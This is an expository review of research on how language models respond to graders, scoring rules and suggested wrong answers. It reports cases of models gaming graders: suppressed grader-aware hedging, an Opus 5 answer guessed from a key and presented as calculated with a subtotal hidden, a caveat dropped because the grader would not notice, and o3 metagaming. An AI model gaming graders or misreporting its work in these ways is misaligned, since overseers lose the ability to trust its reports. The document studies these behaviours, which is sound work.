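To look for unspoken cases, the researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's RL training. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's turns in each episode, translated the internal activity at those tokens into descriptions, and had a Claude model judge whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. In around 5% of the episodes, they found awareness of a grader that the prompt had not suggested and the model never put into words. This figure is an average over training and may not hold for the released model.

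Anthropic thinks the true rate could be higher, since the method examines only a small part of each episode. If signs of a grader appeared at 1% of an episode's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them about 40% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). False alarms would inflate the estimate. If the tool and the judge together wrongly reported a grader at one token in a thousand, they would flag about 5% of episodes in which the model had no grader in mind (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). These rates are hypothetical, but they show why a reliable estimate requires a very accurate method. Other early experiments gave Anthropic some confidence that the signs are not merely hallucinations, but it does not trust the method to give precise rates.

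A second check found that in 0.5% of all sampled episodes the awareness was *exploitative*, meaning that the model was adapting its behavior to game the grader instead of doing what the task intended. This figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, where thinking about the grader's criteria may be harmless, so the exploitative episodes are not simply a tenth of those in the 5%.

Anthropic believes that reasoning about graders and awareness of being tested together had only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behavior. The finished model misled users about its work less often than earlier models. However, an instance of Mythos Preview that reviewed a draft of the assessment objected that none of the evaluations specifically tested for gaming the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements. General honesty tests could easily miss a model that hedged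 more for one grader than for another.

### An effect on hedging in Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic studied grader awareness in more depth in Mythos 5. It used a version of the model that it says differs from the released one in ways that could considerably change the results. The study covered coding tasks from training, which the company had sorted by how easily a model could exploit an LLM judge.

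The researchers again translated 50 random tokens from each transcript, but this time a Claude model also considered the context before deciding whether the awareness was exploitative or *nominal*, meaning that the model just notes that a grader exists. In the planet example, "someone will mark this" would be nominal, while "this grader will probably believe it's Uranus" would be exploitative if it shaped the answer. Most of the awareness was nominal. Both kinds were considerably more common in the tasks with exploitable graders, where they also increased over the course of training. The exploitative kind almost never occurred in other tasks.

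Since the translations can be unreliable, the researchers checked them with a simpler measure. They compared the model's internal activity on a sentence saying that it was writing code with its activity on similar sentences adding that someone would grade it. The difference is a direction in the model's activity that roughly represents being graded. Transcripts judged grader-aware from the translations also matched this direction more closely.

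The researchers suppressed the same directions while the model worked on tasks with exploitable graders, using an intervention weak enough to leave the quality of its output almost unchanged. When writing to users, the model became less likely to hedge minor decisions by flagging them as judgment calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward for its behavior also fell, which suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits. The researchers noticed little change in the content of the solutions, though they did not measure this.

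This intervention changed how strongly the model represented a grader, and the model hedged more when that representation was stronger. Right-or-wrong marking with an answer key encourages the opposite, but the result fits the variant of the worked example in which a grader without a key prefers noncommittal replies. The fit is loose because the hedges concerned small programming choices, not the probability that an answer was true. Anthropic also did not compare graders that had an answer key with graders that didn't.

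The model showed little grader awareness in records of real use within the company. To test whether this explained why it wrote differently there, the researchers edited some training prompts to look more like real use. The edits made the habits less common and lowered the reward, but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also encourage the habits. The model may have learned to respond this way to prompts that look like training tasks, without thinking about a grader.

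### Guessing the answer key in Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes several examples that concern answer keys or confidence. In one multiple-choice question about a company's accounts, the model calculated $3,300, which was not among the options. It then tried to guess which option the key listed and chose an option of about $3,600. It presented this as the result of its calculation and left out a subtotal that would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic found misleading answers at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

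Milder overconfidence was more common. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training, and the clearest worrying pattern was that the model gave confident final answers that its own reasoning did not support. In a puzzle about folding a cube, the model wrote in its private reasoning that the "typical answer" was B and that it would choose that. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonal lines consistent, as though it had checked. Most cases involved mathematics, and in some the model used clues in the problem to guess what the grader was like.

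A grader that compares only the final answer with a key could encourage this pattern. A guess might earn a point, and an invented explanation would not lose any, because the grader cannot check the stated reasons or confidence. Anthropic does not connect the pattern to any particular kind of grader, though. A model might also invent explanations because it has learned that answers usually come with them.

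In an expense audit, the model noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It planned to include both charges and note the overlap. As it reasoned about this, the descriptions of its internal activity included "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the doubled total without the note. If the description is accurate, the model dropped the caveat because it expected the grader to overlook the problem. Anthropic reports that such descriptions often justify the model's choices by what a grader will or won't check, but it did not test whether suppressing the activity would restore the note.

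Opus 5 also wrote less often than its recent predecessors about being in a test, and Anthropic could not identify why. Unspoken grader awareness still appeared, including once in a session outside training. A decline in written suspicion therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped considering its graders.

### The dispute over what the transcripts mean

In an online forum for AI safety researchers, one critic of the work on o3 objected to the concept of metagaming itself. The critic argued that a model receives only text, and any capable model will consider what kind of process produced it. Which thoughts lie "outside the story" depends on the intentions of whoever wrote the scenario, which the model can't see. In this view, a model that notices a scenario is artificial has simply read it well. The critic also saw a problem with the definition, since a model that reasons about how to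 avoid metagaming is arguably already metagaming.

Critics singled out a transcript in which o3 had to say whether the question it was answering was part of how developers oversee its behavior. It is hard to see how a model could answer that without thinking about oversight. One researcher replied that they had included the transcript to show how tangled the reasoning can become, and agreed that the concept is loose and needs improvement. The researcher said it still describes something real, because in other transcripts the model had an ordinary task and brought up monitors and rewards that appeared nowhere in the task.

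Schoen and Nitishinskaya were cautious about what the transcripts show. They wrote that metagaming is not harmful in itself and accompanies both good and bad behavior. They found no sign that o3 had adopted a malicious character, and successful cheating remained very rare during this part of its training. They also stated that a reader can't tell from the chain of thought why a model took a misaligned action. In the forum, one of the researchers compared trying to do so to reading tea leaves, because a long chain of thought can fit several incompatible explanations. Likewise, "So we can lie" was a step in the model's reasoning in the survey transcript, but it may not have decided the outcome.

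The critic also objected that many faults people meet in everyday use persist even after the model has acknowledged that the user dislikes them, which makes them look more like reflexes left over from training than attempts to please anyone. The critic accepted that models can adapt to what they think a grader wants, citing the experiments with implanted beliefs. The remaining disagreement is about how much ordinary behavior this explains. If hedging is a reflex, it should persist after the model is told that the grader has the answer key, but if it is meant to win approval, it should change, provided the model believes what it is told.

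## Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

The simplest way to tell a model how its answers will be graded is to write the scoring rule into the prompt. A rule such as "one point for a correct answer, minus three for a wrong one" implies that the grader has an answer key, without revealing anything about the answers in it. Researchers can also calculate the best response to the rule, so they can check whether a model changes its behavior after reading it and whether it changes by the right amount. Most of the experiments have measured abstention.

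### Making wrong answers cost points

Marking answers only as right or wrong favors guessing over abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They tested the models first with the questions alone, then with an added instruction never to abstain, because abstaining would count as incorrect.

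| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini has the higher accuracy even though it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, GPT-5-mini would average about −0.05 per question and o4-mini about −0.56. With the added instruction, GPT-5-mini went from declining most questions to guessing at nearly all of them. A short statement about marking can therefore change a model's answers a great deal. But this statement also included an instruction to guess, so GPT-5-mini may have been following that instruction rather than responding to the scoring rule.

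Kalai and colleagues propose that tests stop rewarding guesses by deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt, as some exams for people do. The prompt would give a confidence threshold *t*, and the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident of being correct.

The right penalty follows from the threshold. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being correct then expects to earn *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* by answering. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Setting that break-even point equal to *t* and solving for *L* gives

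*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The table works this out for the model in the planet example, which is 60% sure of Neptune.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score for answering | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Neptune |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Neptune |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | I don't know |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | I don't know |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2 instead of 3. Anyone who copies the prompt will give the model an instruction that conflicts with the scoring, because a penalty of 2 puts the break-even point at two thirds. A model that was 70% sure would be told to abstain, even though answering would earn it 0.1 points on average.

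### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested stated thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, again with SimpleQA. Their prompts offered 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining, instead of penalizing wrong answers. The best reply is the same under both scoring rules, because subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this scale to the one with penalties. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining.

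The table gives each model's average score when a wrong answer costs one point, with and without a prompt that explains the marking.

| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated (*t* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when the prompt stated the rule, and they abstained more as the threshold rose, but still not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, every model scored less than the zero it would have earned by declining every question. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions and gets a share *a* of those right, its average score at threshold *t* is *k*(*a* − *t*)/(1 − *t*). A negative score at 0.75 therefore means the model was right on fewer than three quarters of the questions it answered.

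The scores don't show why. A model might follow the rule but overestimate its chance of being right, or it might estimate that chance reasonably well but fail to compare it with the threshold. These results are for models available in February 2026, and later models may respond differently.

### The wording or the number

When a prompt states a threshold, the model also learns that it may abstain, and either piece of information could make it abstain more. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these two effects. The study tested three checkpoints from each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The checkpoints were one trained to imitate example responses, one trained further on preferences between responses, and the released version.

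The checkpoints answered 500 short factual questions under no rule or under the rule from Kalai and colleagues, with *t* set to 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. Moon then repeated every condition with one extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
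| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models answered slightly more often when the rule required more caution. Abstention was much higher with any threshold than with none, so the models did react to the presence of a rule, but they hardly reacted to the number in it.

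Abstention with the line was already 93%, which left little room for a higher threshold to raise it. But it didn't rise without the line either, where there was plenty of room. Moon also tested four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and a higher threshold raised that by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Another objection is that a model that abstains at every threshold could be following the rule, because it estimates less than an even chance of being right on almost every question. The released OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5 and got only 32% of those right when forced to answer, so declining them looks reasonable on average. But averaged over the 12 checkpoints, using the models' own signs of confidence better would have let them answer 46% of the questions at this threshold and get 71% of those right.

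Decisions on individual questions are less consistent with models following the stated rule. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9 if its confidence stays the same. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40.1%. Chance variation could explain some reversals, and stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence.

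Moon also varied the wording at a fixed threshold of 0.75. The model abstained 24% of the time when the rule was expressed as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. It abstained 55% of the time with a sentence that mentioned no threshold and just invited it to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. The "I abstain" line both names a way to abstain and forbids any longer reply. Naming a way to abstain probably matters more, since asking only for a short reply reduced abstention to 9%.

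A good score also doesn't prove that a model is following the scoring rule. At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored lower without the rule in the prompt than they would have by always abstaining. With the rule included, they answered 9% of the questions, got 84% of those right and on average scored slightly higher than always abstaining would have, even though they were ignoring the threshold.

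The abstention rates also depend on how abstentions are counted. Moon used an LLM judge, which agreed with checked human and AI labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies. But many of the replies it counted as abstentions didn't say "I don't know" or anything similar in their first sentence. For three of the four model families, this was true of nearly all abstentions without the extra line, and a simple program that looked for such phrases found almost no abstentions.

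### Larger penalties and larger rewards

Other studies have varied the points at stake over a much wider range. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, built a test called RiskEval, in which the penalty for a wrong answer ranges from 0 to 100 points. When the penalty is 100 points, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields.

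The models kept answering almost every question. On the two harder sets, their scores fell sharply as the penalty grew. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

The models' stated confidence hardly changed either, whether a wrong answer lost them a fraction of a point or a hundred points. A model trying to look careful might have reported lower confidence when the penalty was larger. This result is directly relevant to whether models report their confidence differently to different graders, but the grader had the answer key throughout, so it doesn't rule out a change in stated confidence when nobody can check the answer.

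Rewards for abstaining seem to influence models more than penalties do. *I-CALM* asked GPT-5 mini factual questions under announced payoffs of 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then added a reward *r* for saying "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, the model should answer only if *p* − (1 − *p*) is greater than *r*, which means *p* must be greater than (1 + *r*)/2.

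| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 50% | 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% |

Adding a small reward for abstaining cut the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points. Quadrupling the reward, which should have ruled out many more answers, cut the share by only another 4 points. Moon suggests that this fits the results with the open models if the models' answers depend on whether abstaining earns a reward rather than on the size of the reward.

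More extreme payoffs gave similar results. When *I-CALM* raised the penalty from 1 to 100 points, GPT-5 mini still gave about 90% of the answers it would have got right. The paper also tested a rule that awarded 40 points for "I don't know" and 1 point for a correct answer, so declining every question was clearly the best strategy. The model declined more often, but it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right.

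They found that asking a model to state its confidence also changes its behavior. When they removed that request from their full prompt, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 56% to 25%.

By contrast, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that large models abstained more as the threshold in their instructions rose, according to Moon's summary, but they did not follow the rule exactly. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions, when the rule required it to abstain only where it had almost no idea of the answer. The four frontier models also adjusted in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

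It isn't clear why those models responded to the number when most of the others barely did. The prompts may be part of the reason, because Kalai and colleagues spelled out the threshold while RiskEval varied a penalty. But Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small check with penalties, which counts against this explanation. Model size could also matter, since RiskEval included many smaller and cheaper models and Moon's main results come from even smaller ones. The questions differed too, so none of these comparisons isolates a cause.

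### Telling the model how likely it is to be right

To follow a threshold, a model must estimate its chance of being correct and compare that estimate with *t*. Moon designed a probe to test the comparison on its own. The prompt showed the model a question, the model's earlier answer, and the probability that this answer was correct. It then gave the scoring rule and asked the model to either give the answer or abstain.

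Suppose the stated probability is 80%. A model that follows the rule should give the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. If the stated probability is 20% or 95%, its choice should be the same at both thresholds. The measure of responsiveness uses this difference:

responsiveness = *D*₁ − *D*₂

Here *D*₁ is the average fall in the model's probability of giving the answer when *t* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, for stated probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%. *D*₂ is the same average for 20%, 40% and 95%. Subtracting *D*₂ removes any general shift towards caution. A model that followed the rule perfectly would score 1, and a model that ignored the threshold would score 0.

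The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on 50 questions. This measure is strict, because a model that changed its answers gradually instead of at a sharp cutoff would score well below 1 even if its cutoffs were in the right places. Moon calculated a score of 0.22 for one such case, still far above the observed average.

Another weakness of the probe is that a model may not rely fully on the stated probability. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so their low scores don't show that they can't apply a threshold. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability and still barely responded to the threshold, so it is the clearer case of a model failing to apply the rule.

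When the prompt only described a quiz with a candidate answer and left out the actual question and answer, average responsiveness rose to 0.182. Some models seem able to make the comparison in the abstract but fail to make it when given a real answer.

Two larger models show a similar gap. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the ordinary probe and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though on only 20 questions. When they had to judge their own answers with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model that can use a supplied probability won't necessarily produce its own and act on it.

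### Applying the threshold outside the model

If models don't apply a threshold reliably, a separate program can apply it for them. Moon's version has the model answer every question. In a new chat, it shows the model the question and the answer the model gave, asks whether that answer is correct, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". This raw probability is a poor estimate, so the program adjusts it using questions with known answers. It then releases the answer only if the adjusted probability is above *t*.

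This guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. The table compares it with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Answered with the line | Of those, correct | Answered with the program | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

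The program scored clearly better at 0.5, where the models with the line withheld many answers worth giving. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both methods scored about the same as always abstaining.

These figures overstate how well the program works, because Moon adjusted the probabilities with correct answers from the test itself. When the adjustment came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and the test from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, the program answered too often. At a threshold of 0.75 it did worse than the "I abstain" line and worse than always abstaining. When the adjustment came from PopQA and the test from TriviaQA, the program abstained too often but still beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. For OLMo 3, the program needed more than 100 separate training questions with known answers to beat always abstaining at 0.75, and 200 were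 enough.

Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the confidence that models stated in words, without any adjustment. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models, some by a large amount. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero. The models' stated confidence was therefore informative, but it was too high, since no model scored above zero and each would have done better still by declining every question.

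Kalai and colleagues tested a cruder check without using a confidence figure. They had each frontier model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If the answers didn't agree, the system abstained. With a stated penalty of one point, this raised the four models' scores by 0.03 to 0.12.

Applying the threshold outside the model also limits the effect of the model's beliefs about its grader, because the model no longer decides whether to abstain. Those beliefs could still affect the confidence it reports. If a model reported higher confidence when it thought nobody could check its answers, more of them would pass the threshold.

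### What changes when the grader has no key

All these experiments scored answers against known correct ones, whatever the prompt said. They varied the points, the threshold or the invitation to abstain, but never whether the grader knew the answer. Even a prompt with no scoring rule may not have implied that the grader lacked an answer key, because trivia questions appear to have known answers.

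A model that ignores the difference between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 might still respond to whether anyone can check its answer. Using the threshold requires it to compare two probabilities, while noticing that an answer can be checked might only require it to recognize a kind of situation. A model could also precisely follow every threshold because the prompt tells it to, and behave the same way for a grader who couldn't tell whether it was right.

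An experiment comparing descriptions of the grader would need to keep any invitation to abstain the same across conditions, because the "I abstain" line alone raised abstention by 71 percentage points in Moon's main result.

A stated rule could still help isolate the effect of the grader's knowledge, because the same rule can favor opposite replies depending on whether the grader has the key. If the grader has the key, the model that is 60% sure of Neptune and faces a 3-point penalty would earn −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. If the grader has no key and the model expects it to accept any confident answer 90% of the time, the expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. A model that maximizes its expected score would then answer, while one that takes "correct" to mean true would still abstain.

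## When a user or a grading key names a wrong answer

In many experiments on sycophancy, the prompt attributes a wrong answer to a user, an expert or a grading key, and researchers count how often the model gives that answer. Unlike a scoring rule or a hidden key, the prompt shows the model a specific answer, which is evidence about what is right and which the model can copy without working anything out.

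### When copying is reasonable

Copying a key that is right 95% of the time was reasonable in the planet example, but a less reliable source may not justify it. Suppose the model gives Neptune a probability *c* of being the heavier planet, and a source that is right with probability *r* names Uranus. If the source is equally reliable whichever planet is heavier, Bayes' rule gives

probability of Uranus = (1 − *c*)*r* / [(1 − *c*)*r* + *c*(1 − *r*)]

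This is above one half only when *r* is greater than *c*, so a truthful model should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's own confidence. The table gives the probability of Uranus after the source names an answer.

| How often the source is right | Model was 60% sure of Neptune | Model was 95% sure of Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 50% | 40% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 32% |

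A model that optimizes only for its score would copy a grading key however unreliable the key was, because the key decides the score even when it is wrong. So copying a key is evidence of reward-seeking only if the model has good evidence that the key is wrong.

### Users who claim expertise

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven open models of roughly 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed a wrong option, which the researchers picked at random. The models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

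The figure overstates how many answers the user changed, because it includes questions on which a model would have chosen the same wrong option anyway. A model guessing at random among four options would agree with the user 25% of the time.

In further conditions, the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. Average agreement was 63% for beginners, 61% for intermediates and 62% for experts. The paper reports that the largest difference for any one model was 4.4 percentage points, but its detailed results show 7.2 points for Pythia 6.9B and 4.5 for Qwen2.5 7B. The direction also varied, with Pythia agreeing more with experts and Qwen2.5 agreeing more with beginners.

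The researchers then rewrote the same descriptions in the third person, attributing the belief to "they" instead of "I". The table gives the agreement rate for four of the models.

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", expert | "They", beginner | "They", expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
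| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 70.6% |

Agreement fell, and for some models it now depended on the person's expertise. The four models trained to follow instructions agreed more with a third-person expert than with a third-person beginner, by 6 to 11 points. The other three (Pythia, OPT and Falcon) are base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Expertise raised agreement by at most about 2 points in Pythia and OPT, and lowered it in Falcon.

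These results complicate the paper's explanation that models do not respond to expertise because they do not represent it internally. The paper's evidence is that Llama's internal states were almost the same whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. But Llama did respond to expertise in the third person, so it must have represented the difference in some form in that case.

The base models had not been trained on human ratings, yet they gave the answer of a self-described expert 58% to 88% of the time. This is also evidence that agreement is not always a learned way of getting approval. A weak model seems able to reach high agreement just by repeating an answer that has recently appeared in the text.

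### False claims from authorities

In *PARROT* (2026), Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni gave 22 models 1,302 MMLU questions from 13 subject areas. Each model answered every question twice, once on its own and once with a confident false claim from someone with relevant credentials, such as an experienced physician for medical questions. The table shows how often three OpenAI models gave the answer in the claim.

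| Model | All subjects | International law | Elementary mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 94.2% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The contrast between law and mathematics is therefore large in GPT-4 but small in newer models. Even in mathematics, GPT-4 followed 89% of the false claims about college-level material. Perhaps it resisted those about elementary mathematics because it could check the answer with a short calculation.

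Çelebi and colleagues suggest that models defer most where they are least certain. International law doesn't fit this explanation well, because GPT-4 was right on 85% of the plain questions there, compared with 72% across all subjects. The wording and the kind of expert also varied by subject, so a more persuasive legal script could produce the same pattern.

GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 95% to the wrong answers it adopted when it followed the claims, compared with 87% to its correct answers to the plain questions. These are internal probabilities rather than stated confidence, but a user who asked GPT-4 how sure it was might have received a more confident reply after misleading it than before.

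### Whether the design or the models explain the difference

In *PARROT*, models given identical prompts followed false claims at very different rates, from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Çelebi and colleagues also compared two small Qwen3.5 models before and after assistant training. The training lowered the rate by 13 points in one model and 27 in the other, so it does not always make models more compliant.

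Study design also matters. Qwen2.5 7B gave the wrong answer suggested by a self-described expert 40% of the time in *When Truth Is Overridden* and 69% of the time in *PARROT*. Both studies used MMLU and chose the wrong option at random. But in *PARROT* the expert was "confident" of the answer instead of just believing it, and gave it after the question instead of before. *PARROT* also covered fewer subjects and asked the model to explain its answer. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

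*PARROT* can't isolate the effect of authority, because it has no condition in which someone without credentials makes the same false claim. GPT-4 might have followed any confident user just as often. The study therefore doesn't contradict the finding that a user's claimed expertise has little effect.

The results of Shapira and colleagues do conflict with this. They took questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and attributed the same wrong option to different sources. The models followed credible sources, such as a professor or a textbook, far more often than they followed the user. A claim from a friend or stranger had even less influence than the user's.

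They also described a source as being right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. Some movement toward the source's answer is reasonable even at the lower figures. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, where a guesser would be right about 10% of the time. If a source that is right half the time spreads its errors evenly over the nine other options, its choice should become nine times as likely relative to each of the others. At 20% accuracy, the factor is still 2.25. The experiment did not measure how sure the models were before they saw the source's answer, so it can't show whether they moved too far.

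In another condition, the user and a more trustworthy outside source named different wrong options. When models abandoned their original answer, they switched to the source's option more often than to the user's. If these switches came mainly from a tendency to please the user, models would have chosen the user's option more often.

Expertise had a strong effect here and almost none in *When Truth Is Overridden*. This could be because the models here were much more capable or because the credentials belonged to an outside source instead of the user. The third-person results support the second explanation, since expertise had some effect even on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when it belonged to someone other than the user. But that effect was modest, so capability probably matters too. Separating the two explanations would require asking frontier models the same questions with the user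 claiming the professor's credentials.

Models that resist users' wrong suggestions can also resist correct ones. In a comparison that included both kinds, Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5 but also harder to correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted 27% and Sonnet 5 adopted 98%.

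Shapira and colleagues found the same link inside two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights (the adjustable numbers a model learns) that contributed to agreement with users' false claims, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. This supports the researchers' view that factual sycophancy is excessive updating.

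### Answers attributed to a grading key

The experiments described so far did not present the wrong answer as coming from a grading key. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) did so in one of several hints given to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered them again with hints that all pointed to the same wrong option. One hint stated that an automated grading system was looking for an exact match, and gave "the expected answer in the grading key".

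For each hint, the next table gives the share of the 5,976 runs in which a model switched to the suggested answer, calculated from the paper's counts. The last column gives the share of those switches in which a Claude model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Source of the wrong answer | Switched to it | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key obtained without authorization | 54% | 79.4% |
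| Key used by the automated grader | 47% | 77.7% |
| Stanford professor | 34% | 53.9% |
| Answer-key tag in the question's data | 26% | 69.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 11% | 35.5% |

The paper's text ranks the professor above the grader's key, but its counts show the opposite. Models followed the grader's key in almost half of all runs, and in about one in ten they did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning.

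The acknowledgment rates depend on the method used to measure them. A second procedure, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 80.6% for the grader's key, close to the first result. For the professor it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the first method. Much of the difference between the two professor figures probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor without clearly relying on what the professor said. The table's contrast, in which models acknowledge the key more often than the professor, is therefore much less certain than it appears.

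In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints it followed, compared with 39% in an earlier study by other researchers. Young attributes the difference partly to using more explicit hints.

Models mentioned the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. In a rougher keyword count across all the hints, they mentioned it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%.

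The unauthorized key had slightly more influence than the grading key, even though that hint did not mention a grader, so models may copy a grading key for reasons other than earning points. However, the unauthorized-key hint also included an instruction to use the information, which may have raised the figure. The answer-key tag had much less influence than either, perhaps because a tag is easier to overlook or distrust than a sentence.

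The models may simply have taken each key as good evidence of the correct answer. In a comparison that involved no grader, Shapira and colleagues similarly found that frontier models were especially likely to adopt a wrong answer returned by a lookup tool, and most were nearly as likely to adopt it when the user merely reported the tool's result.

A chain of thought that mentions the key doesn't show why the model then chose the key's answer. The model could have taken the key as evidence of the correct answer, or it could have chosen the answer that would earn the point. These explanations would predict different answers if the prompt established that the key was wrong on this question but would still decide the score. Young did not include such a condition.

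### Judging a speaker instead of a statement

All these questions had correct answers. Models might be more compliant when a task calls for judgment, and several studies come close to testing this.

In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) come closest to changing the framing alone. They asked five models to judge a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In one version, the model had to decide whether a statement was correct. In the other, one speaker asked the question, a second speaker answered it, and the model had to decide whether the second speaker was correct.

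| Model | True answer, statement | True answer, speaker | False answer, statement | False answer, speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% | 75.1% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% | 75.4% | 90.4% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% | 37.0% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 25.7% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

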